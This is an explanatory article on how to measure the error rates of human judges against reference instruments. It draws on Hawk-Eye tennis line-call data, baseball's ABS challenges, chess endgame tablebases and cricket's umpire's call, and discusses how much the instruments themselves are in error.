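# Measuring the error rates of human judges against automated instruments

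## What it takes to call a human judgement an error

The error rate of a human judge is the share of decisions, within a stated set, that the judge got wrong. Measuring it requires comparing each decision with a record of the facts that is more trustworthy than the judge's own impression. For a long time few fields had such a record, so people argued about how good referees or doctors were without being able to count their mistakes. Cameras and tracking software now provide one in a few settings, including professional tennis and Major League Baseball (MLB), where they record the ball's path independently of the officials' calls. Error rates are harder to measure in courts, hospitals and offices where people check the output of AI systems, because the right answer is often unclear.

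Suppose a tennis line umpire calls a forehand out near the baseline, and a camera system then reconstructs the bounce and shows the ball touching the line by 5 millimetres. To call the umpire wrong, we first need to know which rule applied. Under the International Tennis Federation's *Rules of Tennis* (2026), a ball that touches a line is in. We also need to know what the umpire decided before anybody corrected it. Finally, we need a measurement of the bounce and a reason to trust it over the umpire's eyes. Here, 5 millimetres is not far above the average error of 3.6 millimetres reported for Hawk-Eye, the camera system that professional tennis adopted. If we want to assess the umpire as well as the call, it may also matter what a person standing in that spot could have seen.

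The *reference standard* is the measurement that researchers treat as correct when they score a judgement. The *initial call* is the human's decision before any review or reversal. The *disagreement rate* is the share of cases in which the human and the instrument differ, regardless of which is wrong. Treating it as the human's error rate assumes that the instrument is always right.

Errors come in two kinds. A *false positive* reports something that is absent, and a *false negative* misses something that is present. These labels are clear when a doctor is looking for a tumour. In tennis they depend on whether we think of the official as looking for balls that land in or balls that land out, so plainer names are safer. An official makes a *mistaken "out" call* when the ball landed in, and a *mistaken "in" call* when it landed out.

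### One table, several error rates

Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, counted both kinds of mistake in professional men's singles. The table below covers 109 matches in which Hawk-Eye recorded the bounces but players could not yet use it to contest a call. It includes only balls that landed within 100 millimetres of a line (a tennis ball is 67 millimetres across).

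| | Officials called "in" | Officials called "out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball landed in | 1,216 | 217 (mistaken "out" calls) | 1,433 |
| Ball landed out | 147 (mistaken "in" calls) | 1,042 | 1,189 |
| Total | 1,363 | 1,259 | 2,622 |

The officials and Hawk-Eye disagreed on 364 of the 2,622 balls, a disagreement rate of 13.9 per cent. Almog and colleagues use Hawk-Eye as their reference standard, so they also treat this as the officials' error rate.

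The rate for each kind of mistake depends on the denominator. Of the balls that landed in, the officials called 15.1 per cent out, and of the balls that landed out, they called 12.4 per cent in. These rates measure how well the officials recognise good and bad balls. A player deciding whether to object to an "out" call needs to know the share of "out" calls that were wrong, which was 17.2 per cent. For "in" calls, it was 10.8 per cent.

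The choice of balls affects the error rate even more. Hawk-Eye recorded 71,630 bounces in these matches, most of them nowhere near a line. If the officials made no mistakes on the bounces left out of the 13.9 per cent figure, their error rate over all bounces was about 0.5 per cent. Neither percentage is the true figure for "the accuracy of tennis officials", because each applies only to a particular set of balls.

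The Hawk-Eye files contain the position of each bounce and the winner of each point, but not what the officials called, so Almog and colleagues inferred the mistakes from what happened next. They counted a mistaken "in" call when a player hit the ball out but still won the point, or when at least three more strokes followed a ball that landed out. They counted a mistaken "out" call when every stroke of a point landed in but the last player to hit the ball lost, or when a second serve followed a first serve that had landed in.

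At tournaments where Hawk-Eye could overturn a call, the researchers first had to reconstruct the officials' original calls. The officials initially got 1,769 of 14,190 close balls wrong, or 12.5 per cent, and review reversed 489 of those mistakes. Counting only the final decisions would have given 1,280 mistakes, or 9.0 per cent, and credited the officials with the machine's corrections. The reconstruction was imperfect, matching 136 of 144 player challenges to the correct point when the researchers checked it against video of 43 matches.

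### Line calls and challenges in tennis

In the matches that Almog and colleagues studied, a full crew had up to ten officials: a chair umpire and usually nine line umpires, who each judged whether balls near particular lines bounced in or out. Under ITF rules, the chair umpire may overrule a line umpire only immediately, only when sure of a clear mistake, and never because a player has protested. If neither official can make the call, the players replay the point. The data do not identify individual officials, so the table above measures crews, with any overrules included.

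A player may challenge the crew's decision on a shot that ended the point, or stop playing during a rally to challenge a call. Hawk-Eye combines pictures from six to ten cameras into a three-dimensional path of the ball, and a stadium screen shows where it landed. That result is final, but if the system cannot produce one, the original call stands. Under the current rules, each player may make three unsuccessful challenges per set, plus one more in a tie-break, and any number of successful ones.

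The consequences of a reversal depend on which mistake the crew made. If Hawk-Eye shows that a ball called in was out, the challenger ordinarily wins the point. If a ball called out was in, the call has already interrupted the rally, so the chair umpire must judge whether the call hindered a player, and either order a replay or award the point to the player who hit the ball. A mistaken "out" call can therefore lead to a second human judgement, which the players may also dispute.

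### Strike zones and ABS challenges in baseball

In baseball, a pitcher throws the ball towards a catcher, and a batter standing between them tries to hit it. When the batter does not swing, the plate umpire, who watches from behind the catcher, decides whether the pitch passed through the *strike zone*. A pitch through the zone is a strike, and one that misses it is a ball. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base.

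The strike zone is a box above home plate. Its top is midway between the batter's shoulders and the top of the uniform trousers, and its bottom is just below the kneecap, both measured when the batter is in position to swing (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026, *Inside Baseball*). Under the rulebook, the ball need only clip the zone to count as a strike. The umpire therefore has to judge a fast-moving ball against an invisible boundary that changes with every batter.

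The Automated Ball-Strike system (ABS) has decided challenged calls in MLB since the 2026 season. It uses Hawk-Eye cameras and a simpler zone than the rulebook's, adopted after years of trials. Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, on MLB's statistics site, describes a zone 17 inches wide, the width of home plate, running from 27 to 53.5 per cent of the batter's height. For a batter six feet tall, the zone runs from about 19 to 38.5 inches off the ground. The system measures the pitch as it crosses the middle of the plate.

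The human umpire still calls every pitch on which the batter does not swing. MLB's guide for fans, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), sets out how players can contest the result:

- Each team starts the game with two challenges. It keeps a challenge that succeeds and loses one only when ABS confirms the umpire's call.
- Only the batter, the pitcher or the catcher may challenge, by tapping the cap or helmet within about two seconds of the pitch and without help from teammates or the dugout.
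- If the game goes into extra innings, a team with no challenges left at the start of an inning receives one.

A graphic on the scoreboard then shows where the pitch went. In the spring-training trial of 2025 each challenge took 13.8 seconds on average.

ABS and Hawk-Eye track the ball whether or not anybody challenges the call, which makes them useful for estimating error rates. In that trial, the system failed to track only four of 88,534 pitches. An analyst can therefore score the calls players accepted as well as the few they contested.

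### Instruments that exposed human error

Scientists were measuring one another's errors long before cameras could. In 1796 Nevil Maskelyne, Britain's Astronomer Royal, dismissed Kinnebrook, an assistant at Greenwich whose timings of stars crossing the wires in a telescope kept differing from Maskelyne's. Maskelyne was in effect using his own timings as the reference standard. About two decades later Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel, at the Königsberg Observatory in Prussia, compared his timings with an assistant's and found that his were more than a second earlier. The comparison alone could not show whose timings were closer to the truth.

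Astronomers called such differences the *personal equation*. They tried to reduce the differences by training observers and by building timing devices that took over part of the task. They also estimated each observer's habitual bias to subtract it from the data, which treats the observer as an instrument that needs calibration.

Mills (2017), in *Umpire Analytics*, describes how the baseball commissioner's office asked team officials in the 1990s to chart pitches by hand. In 2001 the league began testing QuesTec in a few ballparks, and it later extended the system to 13. QuesTec used cameras to locate each pitch at the front of home plate. Umpires were supposed to receive a CD-ROM showing where each pitch had gone and how they had called it. The umpire Jerry Crawford said he threw his discs in the trash. Some players also disliked the system, and in 2003 the pitcher Curt Schilling smashed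 one of its cameras.

A newer camera system, PITCHf/x, began supplying public data in mid-2007. By 2008 anyone could download the location of every regular-season pitch and the umpire's call, and outsiders began to publish their own grades of umpires. MLB moved its official grading to PITCHf/x in 2009.

In March 2006, a professional men's tennis tournament at Key Biscayne, Florida, let players challenge calls with Hawk-Eye. The US Open and many other tournaments followed that year. Unlike QuesTec, which only graded umpires after the game, Hawk-Eye could reverse a call during the match. A system that checks a human decision after it is made and can reverse it performs *algorithmic review*. Hawk-Eye had already recorded some tournaments in 2005, before players there could challenge calls, which made the table above possible.

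Baseball took much longer to give its cameras the same power. MLB began testing ABS outside the major leagues in 2019 and brought it into regular-season games in 2026. By then, some tennis tournaments had moved from reviewing human line calls to making the calls electronically, which leaves no human line calls to score. Wimbledon replaced its line judges in 2025, after 147 years, according to GB News' *Wimbledon breaks tradition with introduction of new rules ahead of 2026 tournament* (2026).

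### Four views of a disagreement

Line calls are an unusually simple case. The ball landed somewhere, and an official rarely has private information that would justify a different answer. Almog and colleagues contrast this with bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant should go free until trial. To call a release mistaken, one has to weigh the risk of letting the defendant go against the cost of detention. Nobody can observe whether a defendant whom the judge detained would have returned to court, and the judge may know something that an algorithm does not. With such cases in mind, people have understood a disagreement between human and instrument in four ways:

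- The human erred, because the instrument measures the facts so much better than a person can that any difference counts as the person's mistake.
- Either of them may have erred, because the instrument has an error of its own, which Mills puts at about half an inch in either direction for PITCHf/x.
- They applied different rules, as Wang and colleagues argue of baseball, where the strike zone in practice has always mixed the rulebook's definition with the umpires' own way of enforcing it.
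- Whether the decision was an error depends on its outcome, on the costs of each kind of mistake and on what the judge knew, so that a bail judge who departs from an algorithm's prediction may have decided correctly.

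## The view that disagreement with the instrument is human error

The view that the human is wrong whenever human and instrument differ is easiest to defend in professional tennis. The line does not move, the rule is the same for every player, and an official can only call a ball "in" or "out", exactly one of which is correct. Almog and colleagues treat Hawk-Eye's reading as the truth, as the men's tour does. Unlike a bail judge, a line judge has no obvious private information that the instrument lacks. The line judge has only an impression of where the ball landed, which the cameras measure to within a few millimetres on average.

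Hawk-Eye also recorded every bounce, whether or not a player objected to the call. Without such a record, researchers have to work from the calls that players chose to challenge. *Perceptual uncertainty and line-call challenges in professional tennis* (Mather, 2008) used challenges from 2006 and 2007. According to The Scientist's *Game, set, matching umpire calls in tennis*, Mather simulated a player and an umpire who each judged the bounce with a small random error, and the player challenged whenever the two disagreed. Mather concluded that both players and officials could locate a bounce with an uncertainty of less than 40 millimetres.

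A review of AI in badminton, *From prediction to execution*, reports that Hawk-Eye overturned 39.3 per cent of the 1,473 calls that players challenged in those two years. That figure does not measure the officials' overall error rate, because players challenge the calls they think are wrong. A model of perceptual uncertainty fitted to the same challenges predicted that officials would misjudge about 8 per cent of balls within 100 millimetres of a line. Almog and colleagues counted initial calls at tournaments with challenges and found an error rate of 12.5 per cent. The two figures cover different sets of tournaments, so we cannot attribute the whole of this large gap to the model's lack of data on unchallenged calls. But a complete record of calls removes the need to guess how players decide what to challenge.

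### Recovering the officials' original calls

The record includes every bounce but not the calls, which Almog and colleagues reconstructed for 698 men's singles matches at 35 tournaments. Players could challenge calls in 589 of these matches but not in the other 109, which were played at seven tournaments.

The researchers started from Hawk-Eye's official files for March 2005 to March 2009, which contain 1.8 million bounces from more than 1,800 matches. They excluded clay tournaments because players there could ask the chair umpire to inspect the ball's mark and change the call, and the files do not show when that happened.

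They then needed a record of the challenges. Suppose Anna hits a ball 8 millimetres beyond the baseline and the officials let play continue. Her opponent stops, challenges the call and wins the point. The Hawk-Eye file shows that Anna's last shot landed out and she lost the point, just as it would if the officials had called the ball out. Only the record of the challenge shows that the officials made a mistake. The economist Ran Abramitzky and three colleagues had already compiled such records from umpires' match sheets.

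Linking each challenge to the right point was difficult because the sheets sometimes left out the score or swapped the two players' scores. The researchers wrote a procedure with eight passes. The first pass linked a challenge to a bounce only if the set, game, score and player all agreed, and if the two recorded distances from the line differed by less than 35 millimetres. Later passes relaxed these requirements, and the last accepted the nearest match in distance by the same player in the same set. The procedure linked 2,038 of the 2,108 challenges at the 28 tournaments with review.

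The researchers restored the original call wherever a challenge had succeeded, then looked for points that continued in a way that contradicted where the ball bounced, such as a second serve after a first serve that landed in. They used video of the matches to refine the rules for identifying these points. The rules require three more strokes after a ball that landed out, because players often keep hitting briefly after the point is over and two strokes were too few. The rule for first serves applies only within 40 millimetres of the line because it was less accurate farther away.

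The video also showed how accurate the linking procedure was. It linked 143 of the 144 challenges in the audited matches, but seven of those links, or 4.9 per cent, were to the wrong point. Three of the seven came from the last pass, which made only five links. These mistakes affect only the matches with review. The 109 earlier matches had no challenges to link, so their error rates depend only on the bounce locations and the rules.

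The rules probably miss some mistakes. If the officials fail to call a ball out and the opponent immediately hits a winner, the file looks the same as it would after a correct "out" call. The rules also don't count first serves that the officials wrongly called out when the ball landed more than 40 millimetres inside the line. Both gaps make the officials' error rate look lower than it was.

### How the error rate rises near the line

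The 109 matches without review show how officials performed before a machine could overrule them, although Almog and colleagues do not know whether the officials were aware that Hawk-Eye was recording. In a 2024 version of their paper, they put the error rate across all bounces at 0.61 per cent, slightly more than the close calls alone account for. Combining that figure with their counts of close calls gives the following breakdown by distance.

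| Distance from the line | Bounces | Mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 20 mm | 556 | 183 | 32.9% |
| 20 to 100 mm | 2,066 | 181 | 8.8% |
| More than 100 mm | about 69,000 | about 70 | about 0.1% |
| All bounces | about 71,600 | about 440 | 0.6% |

Balls that landed within 20 millimetres of the line accounted for 0.8 per cent of bounces but about 42 per cent of the mistakes. An average match had about five such balls, and the officials got between one and two of them wrong.

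Overall accuracy barely reflects how well officials judge close calls. The officials were right on 99.4 per cent of all bounces. A crew that performed just as well everywhere else but tossed a coin for every ball within 20 millimetres would make about 278 mistakes on those balls instead of 183, and its overall accuracy would still be 99.3 per cent. Even a crew that got all 556 of those balls wrong would be right 98.9 per cent of the time.

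The officials also made mistakes more often on balls that landed just inside the line (about 40 per cent) than on balls that landed just outside it (about 25 per cent). Of the 556 closest balls, about 287 landed in and 269 landed out, but the officials called only about 238 in. Mistaken "out" calls must therefore have outnumbered mistaken "in" calls by 49. Since there were 183 mistakes in total, about 116 were mistaken "out" calls and 67 were mistaken "in" calls.

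A known visual illusion could explain this pattern. *Perceptual mislocalization of bouncing balls by professional tennis referees* (Whitney, Wurnitsch and colleagues, 2008) argues that people see a fast-moving ball as slightly farther along its path than it is, so a ball that lands just inside the line seems to land beyond it. According to Scientific American's *Tennis refs are people, too*, Whitney's team found that mistakes were overwhelmingly more likely on "out" calls. *Science uncovers the ins and outs of tennis line calls* (University of Sussex, 2008) reports that Mather looked for the illusion in the challenge data and found no sign of it.

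The reconstructed calls fall between these two findings. About 60 per cent of the mistakes within 100 millimetres of the line were "out" calls. The true share may be lower, because the reconstruction misses some mistaken "in" calls.

Officials misjudged serves about as often as other shots, even though serves in these matches averaged 148 kilometres an hour, against 82 for other shots. Within 20 millimetres of the line, they got 32.5 per cent of serves and 33.3 per cent of other shots wrong. Within 100 millimetres, the rates were 13.9 and 13.8 per cent. Almog and colleagues suggest that anticipation makes up for the extra speed, since officials know when a serve is coming and roughly where it should land. The direction of view may also matter, since Mather found that calls on the baseline and service line were harder than calls on the sidelines and centre line.

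### Chess positions with a provable answer

Hawk-Eye estimates where a ball landed, but in some chess positions a computer can prove which moves are correct, so there is no measurement error. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used these positions in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* to study what best predicts a human mistake.

If both sides play perfectly, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. For most positions nobody can work out which, but computers have solved all positions with six or fewer pieces on the board. They start from positions where the game is over, such as checkmate, and work backwards until they have the result of every position. This catalogue is called an *endgame tablebase*. Anderson and colleagues define a *blunder* as a move that worsens the result a player could have forced, for example by turning a win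 into a draw.

They considered using a chess engine instead, which would have let them study whole games. Engines easily beat the best human players, but the move they score highest is not guaranteed to be the best one. An engine may score one move above another when both lead to the same result, so a player who chooses the lower-scored move has not necessarily made a mistake. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) compares players' moves with those of an engine of similar strength and finds that departing from the engine's choice can lead to better results. Disagreement with a strong instrument is therefore weaker evidence of error than disagreement with a tablebase.

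Anderson and colleagues took about 200 million games from the Free Internet Chess Server, where amateurs play, and about one million tournament games between the world's strongest players. They kept every position with six or fewer pieces, except those in which the player to move was already losing, since no move could make the result worse. That left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players.

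They measured difficulty by the share of legal moves that are blunders, which they call the *blunder potential*. If a player has 30 legal moves and 27 of them are blunders, the blunder potential is 0.9. A player who moved at random would blunder 90 per cent of the time. Real players do much better, and a simple model roughly matches how often they go wrong. It assumes that a player is *c* times as likely to choose any given good move as any given blunder. If β is the blunder potential, the predicted error rate is:

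error rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best-fitting value of *c* was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. In the position with 27 blunders and three good moves, the good moves have a total weight of 3 × 15 = 45 for an amateur, and the blunders have a total weight of 27. The predicted error rate is therefore 27 / (45 + 27), or 37.5 per cent. The table below also applies the formula to easier positions.

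| Blunder potential | Predicted error rate, amateurs | Predicted error rate, top players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.7 | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

Top players make far fewer mistakes than amateurs in the same kind of position. But the model also predicts that top players make mistakes more often in the most dangerous positions than amateurs do in safe ones, and this held in actual games. Chess players have an *Elo rating*, a number calculated from their past results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 0.91 points per game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often in positions with a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did in positions with a blunder potential of 0.3.

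Anderson and colleagues then tested how well each factor predicts whether a player will blunder. They built a set of 600,000 amateur decisions, half of them blunders, so that guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Time left on the player's clock | 53% |
| Ratings of both players | 55% |
| Blunder potential alone | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
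| Difficulty, ratings and time together | 75% |

Adding skill and time did not improve a model that already included the measures of difficulty. Skill still matters when difficulty is held constant. When the researchers looked at 25 common positions one at a time, the player's rating alone predicted blunders with 62 per cent accuracy. Ratings can help predict who wins a whole game but be a poor guide to whether the next move will be a mistake.

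In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. Deliberate risk-taking does not seem to explain this. In the examples Anderson and colleagues give, the player could force a win and could do no worse than draw, so they had nothing to gain from giving the win away.

In games where each player had three minutes for all their moves, the blunder rate rose steeply as the clock ran out, but when players had more than about ten seconds left, additional time made little difference. Players also blundered more often on moves they spent longer on, even in the same position, probably because people take longer when they do not know what to do. A reviewer who finds more errors in slow decisions should therefore be careful about concluding that slowness caused them.

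A fair comparison of human judges needs either similar cases or separate error rates for each level of difficulty. In the tennis data, about one in five balls within 100 millimetres of the line landed within 20 millimetres of it. If that share rose to one in two and the officials judged balls at each distance as well as before, their error rate within 100 millimetres would go from 13.9 to about 21 per cent. One crew could therefore look much worse than another only because its match had more close calls.

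### When a disagreement counts as a human error

Tennis and chess endgames suggest when it is reasonable to count a disagreement as the human's mistake. Four conditions need to hold:

- The question has a right answer that does not depend on the judge's opinion. A ball either touched the line or did not, and a chess position with six pieces has a known result.
- The instrument is accurate enough for the case at hand. An average error of a few millimetres hardly matters when a ball lands 80 millimetres out, but it matters a great deal when the ball lands 2 millimetres out.
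- The judge and the instrument apply the same rule. A tablebase can score a player's move because both follow the rules of chess.
- The judge does not know anything relevant that the instrument leaves out.

To estimate an error rate, we also need the judge's initial decisions, either all of them or a random sample. In tennis, Hawk-Eye records every bounce, but the initial calls have to be reconstructed, and the reconstruction is good but imperfect.

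Whether a judgment is an error depends on the question being asked. A tablebase shows what happens under perfect play. Suppose two moves both keep a draw, but one sets the opponent a much harder problem. Choosing the other move is not a blunder under the definition that Anderson and colleagues use, although it may give up a real chance of beating a human opponent. They acknowledge that one could reasonably count such a move as a mistake.

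A judge can make errors without being careless. Almog and colleagues use "mistake" for any wrong call, but they accept that one could fairly object to the word, since seeing more accurately takes effort and attention. Mather, quoted by the University of Sussex, thinks some errors are inevitable because the brain cannot locate a fast bounce precisely enough. An official who misjudges 40 per cent of the balls that land just inside the line may be doing about as well as human eyesight allows.

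## The view that the instrument is a second fallible judge

Almog and colleagues count Hawk-Eye as right whenever it disagreed with the officials. Others object that Hawk-Eye is only another judge, though a much better one, and sometimes puts the ball on the wrong side of the line. When Hawk-Eye and an official disagree about a ball that landed within a few millimetres of the line, the official may be right. This is a good reason to doubt Hawk-Eye on very close calls, but it matters much less for the officials' overall error rate.

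### A picture without its margin of error

In the 2007 Wimbledon men's final, the officials called a shot by Rafael Nadal out. Nadal challenged, and Hawk-Eye's reconstruction put the ball 1 millimetre in. His opponent, Roger Federer, was so sure it was out that he asked the umpire to turn the system off. In *You cannot be serious!* (2008), the social scientists Collins and Evans used the dispute to argue that Hawk-Eye gives spectators a false impression of certainty.

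The stadium screen shows an animation, not a recording of the bounce. The cameras take pictures at intervals, and software works out the ball's path between them. Collins and Evans did not know the actual frame rate in tennis, but at 120 pictures a second, a serve at 150 miles an hour would travel about 56 centimetres between pictures. The calculated bounce therefore has a margin of error, but the animation shows the mark and the line with crisp edges. Collins and Evans had met science professors who did not realise they were watching a simulation.

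They wanted the screen to show an error circle around the mark, or the system's confidence as a percentage. If confidence was low, the players could replay the point. They wanted tennis to keep Hawk-Eye, which Collins calls "a great idea and a great machine" in Sports Video Group's *Professors Say Public Needs to Know Sports Dispute Technology Not Perfect* (2008).

They also doubted that "in by 1 millimetre" means anything on grass, where a painted line has no sharp edge and the ball is covered in fuzz. The graphics also add a small distortion. According to the cricket publication Wisden, Hawk-Eye's founder, Paul Hawkins, told an interviewer that when the system measures a ball as 0 millimetres in, the tennis display moves the mark to 1 millimetre in so that viewers can see it touch the line.

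### How often Hawk-Eye could pick the wrong side

Hawk-Eye's reported average error is 3.6 millimetres, but how often its errors change a call depends on how they are spread. Collins and Evans assumed a normal distribution with no bias in any direction, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.5 millimetres. Under that assumption, about one estimate in 20 would be off by more than 9 millimetres, and one in 100 by more than 11.7.

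This calculation assumes that the 3.6 millimetres is measured across the line, the only direction that affects the call. It might instead be the straight-line distance between the true bounce and the estimated one, which includes error along the line. If so, and if the errors are equally large in both directions, the standard deviation across the line is only about 2.9 millimetres.

The table below shows the chance that Hawk-Eye has put a ball on the wrong side, depending on how far from the line it places the ball.

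| Hawk-Eye's distance from the line | Standard deviation 4.5 mm | Standard deviation 2.9 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 41% | 37% |
| 3 mm | 25% | 15% |
| 5 mm | 13% | 4% |
| 10 mm | 1.3% | less than 0.1% |

On these assumptions, Nadal's shot was only slightly more likely in than out. Hawk-Eye conceded in its analysis of the call that it could not prove the ball was in, only that this was likely.

We can also calculate the share of all close balls that Hawk-Eye would misplace. Suppose that balls land evenly across the 20 millimetres on each side of the line, and call the standard deviation *s*. If a ball lands *x* millimetres from the line, Hawk-Eye gets the call wrong when its error is larger than *x* and in the wrong direction. The chance of this is Φ(−*x*/*s*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over the 20 millimetres gives:

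share misplaced ≈ (1/20) ∫₀^∞ Φ(−x/s) dx = s / (20√(2π))

The integral can run to infinity because errors of more than 20 millimetres are so rare. Hawk-Eye's estimated error rate is about 9 per cent when *s* is 4.5 and about 6 per cent when it is 2.9. The officials disagreed with Hawk-Eye on 33 per cent of such balls, so even at the higher rate Hawk-Eye is far more accurate than the officials.

### Hawk-Eye's reply and the tests behind it

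According to Popular Science's *How Accurate Is Hawk-Eye, Tennis's Ball-Caller?*, Hawk-Eye's inventors replied that its errors are not normally distributed, but they did not release the data that would settle the matter. Collins and Evans had already warned that the errors might have a physical upper limit, which would make their calculation too pessimistic.

The tests required in tennis give the reply some support. The ITF told Collins and Evans that no single estimate could be off by more than 10 millimetres in a test of at least 80 bounces, and usually 100 to 120. A system with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 4.5 millimetres would be off by more than that on about 2.7 per cent of bounces, so it would pass a 100-bounce test only about 7 per cent of the time. Hawk-Eye passed its ITF test in 2006, with an average error of 2.6 millimetres according to the company's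 own *ELC How it Works* (2016). If that test used the same limit, Hawk-Eye probably either had a smaller typical error than Collins and Evans assumed or made fewer large errors than a normal distribution would produce.

An average error of 2.6 millimetres would reduce the share of misplaced balls within 20 millimetres to between 4 and 6.5 per cent. But tests differ from matches because the bounces usually come from a ball cannon a few metres away, with no players blocking the cameras. Collins and Evans also suspected that the error is largest in the direction the ball is travelling. If so, an average over all kinds of shot would understate the error for a fast drive landing near the baseline.

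They also objected that only about a tenth of the test bounces landed within 5 millimetres of the line. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because a tester can measure the location error on any bounce and then calculate how often an error of that size would change a close call.

Hawk-Eye also gave another explanation for the Federer dispute. A fast ball flattens and skids when it lands. It can touch the back of the line for an instant and leave the ground well beyond it, so it looks out to a spectator. The dispute could therefore have come from a random error by the machine or a predictable error by the people watching.

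The mark on the court cannot always settle such a dispute. In Dubai in 2007, Hawk-Eye ruled a ball in, but Nadal pointed to a mark outside the line, and even the opponent who had won the challenge agreed with him. But according to the ITF's *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2026), a ball on a hard court may not press firmly enough to leave a mark until some time after it first touches the ground, so the mark can be smaller than the area the ball touched. The ITF instead uses calibrated high-speed video as its reference standard and measures each bounce to the nearest millimetre.

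### Some approved systems may be no better than officials

Tennis now approves line-calling systems at three levels. The highest, Gold, is for elite competitions such as the Grand Slams, according to the ITF's *New classification tiers for electronic line calling systems* (2025). A Gold system may have an average error of up to 5 millimetres on any one line and a maximum error of 10 millimetres. It must also get every call right within 100 millimetres of the line, but a tolerance of 5 millimetres lets it pass even if some calls are wrong. The ITF told Collins and Evans that a system can place a ball 2 millimetres in when it landed 4 millimetres out and still pass.

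Silver and Bronze systems have much looser limits. The table below compares them with the professional officials in Almog and colleagues' study, during the period before players could challenge calls.

| | Correct calls closest to the line | Correct calls farther away, up to 100 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Silver, minimum | 80% | 95% |
| Bronze, minimum | 75% on long lines, 65% on lines across the court | 85% |
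| Officials | 67% | 91% |

The first column covers 25 millimetres on each side of the line for the systems but only 20 for the officials, so it slightly understates the officials' accuracy. An automated system could be officially approved at the Bronze minimum and still be no more accurate than a professional crew. Using it to grade officials would mean comparing two judges of similar quality, so it would not be good enough to serve as a reference standard.

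### What Hawk-Eye's errors do to the officials' error rate

Suppose Hawk-Eye misplaces 9 per cent of the closest balls. We could not simply subtract this from the officials' 33 per cent and conclude that they were wrong 24 per cent of the time. Collins and Evans raised a similar concern about Mather's study of challenges, which also treated Hawk-Eye as correct even when the ball was very close to the line.

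But subtraction assumes that the officials were right about every ball that Hawk-Eye misplaced. Almost all of those balls landed within 10 millimetres of the line, where the officials were often guessing. Hawk-Eye would have misplaced about 50 of the 556 closest balls in the matches without review. Suppose the officials called 60 per cent of those 50 correctly. Hawk-Eye would then score their 30 correct calls as mistakes and their 20 mistakes as correct. These scoring errors mostly cancel out, so the officials' true total would be 173 mistakes instead of the recorded 183, or 31 per cent instead of 33.

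A common correction does better than subtraction but still goes too far. If the official's error rate is *h*, the instrument's is *m*, and their errors are unrelated, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

disagreement rate = h(1 − m) + m(1 − h)

If the disagreement rate is 32.9 per cent and Hawk-Eye's error rate, *m*, is 9 per cent, the officials' error rate, *h*, is about 29 per cent. The formula assumes that officials do as well on the balls Hawk-Eye misplaces as on the rest, but both are more likely to be wrong on the same balls. When a ball lands so close to the line that the official can only guess, the disagreement rate is 50 per cent however often Hawk-Eye is wrong.

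The cancellation works only if the instrument's errors are random. A consistent offset would distort the results more, though mainly the split between the two kinds of mistake. If Hawk-Eye had placed every ball 3 millimetres too far in, about 42 balls that landed just out would have been recorded as in. If the officials called these balls out as often as they did other close balls, about 24 correct "out" calls would count as mistakes and about 18 mistaken "in" calls would count as correct. The true counts would then be about 92 mistaken "out" calls and 85 mistaken "in" calls, rather than 116 and 67, and most of the officials' apparent tendency to call close balls out would disappear.

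Nothing suggests that Hawk-Eye had such an offset, but its average error of 3.6 millimetres doesn't rule one out, because the average ignores the direction of each error. The finding that officials often misjudge the closest balls is therefore more reliable than the finding that they lean towards calling balls out.

### Cricket's "umpire's call"

Cricket uses the same technology with a margin built into the rules. A batter can be out "leg before wicket", or lbw, if the ball hits the batter's leg when it would otherwise have hit the wicket, the three upright stumps behind the batter. The umpire has to judge where the ball would have gone, and Hawk-Eye has to predict it too, by extending the ball's path from the last point at which the cameras saw it moving freely.

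When a team asks for a review and the prediction is close, the umpire's original decision stands, a rule known as "umpire's call". The same predicted path can therefore uphold either an out or a not-out decision. Collins and Evans wrote in the subtitle of a 2012 paper, listed in Cardiff University's *Hawk Eye Debate*, that cricket uses Hawk-Eye well and tennis uses it badly. In the university's announcement of *Bad Call*, their later book with Christopher Higgins, the authors praise cricket for recognising that a predicted path has a region of uncertainty.

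Hawkins gives a less flattering account of the rule's origins. He told Wisden's source that umpires had resisted reviews because they did not want to be shown to be wrong. The officials introducing the system modelled the first margins on the leeway umpires already received when their performance was graded, which made it easier to win support for reviews. Hawkins says Hawk-Eye is far more accurate than the margin implies, and that a sport starting from scratch would probably not need a margin. So the rule protects umpires from doubtful reversals, but we can infer little about the instrument's error from the width of the margin.

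A researcher could treat tennis calls the same way by not scoring any ball that Hawk-Eye placed within, say, 5 millimetres of the line. Mather told Collins and Evans that about 13 per cent of the 1,380 challenges he analysed fell within that distance. This avoids blaming officials for calls that the instrument cannot settle, but it also removes the hardest calls. If the 556 closest balls were spread evenly, about 139 would be left out. If the officials had got half of those wrong, their error rate on the remaining balls would be 27 per cent instead of 33 per cent, even though they had judged no more accurately. An error rate that leaves out doubtful cases should be reported with the number of cases left out.

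### When the instrument is switched off

At Wimbledon in 2025, the first year without line judges, a shot by Sonay Kartal landed clearly beyond the baseline in a match against Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova, but the electronic line-calling system made no call. *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system* (Fendrich, 2025) reported that somebody had accidentally switched the system off for three points. The chair umpire had the players replay the point, which Pavlyuchenkova would have won if the ball had been called out. The All England Club later removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking by hand.

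Hawk-Eye had failed to measure the ball at all, though many people took this as evidence that its measurements were inaccurate. Imprecision matters only within a few millimetres of the line, while an outage can affect any call, however obvious. Umpires are also a much better safeguard against outages than against imprecision, because they can often see that a ball landed well beyond the baseline but can't reliably correct a reading that is 3 millimetres off. The club's chief executive said that the umpire had made the calls himself on the two previous points.

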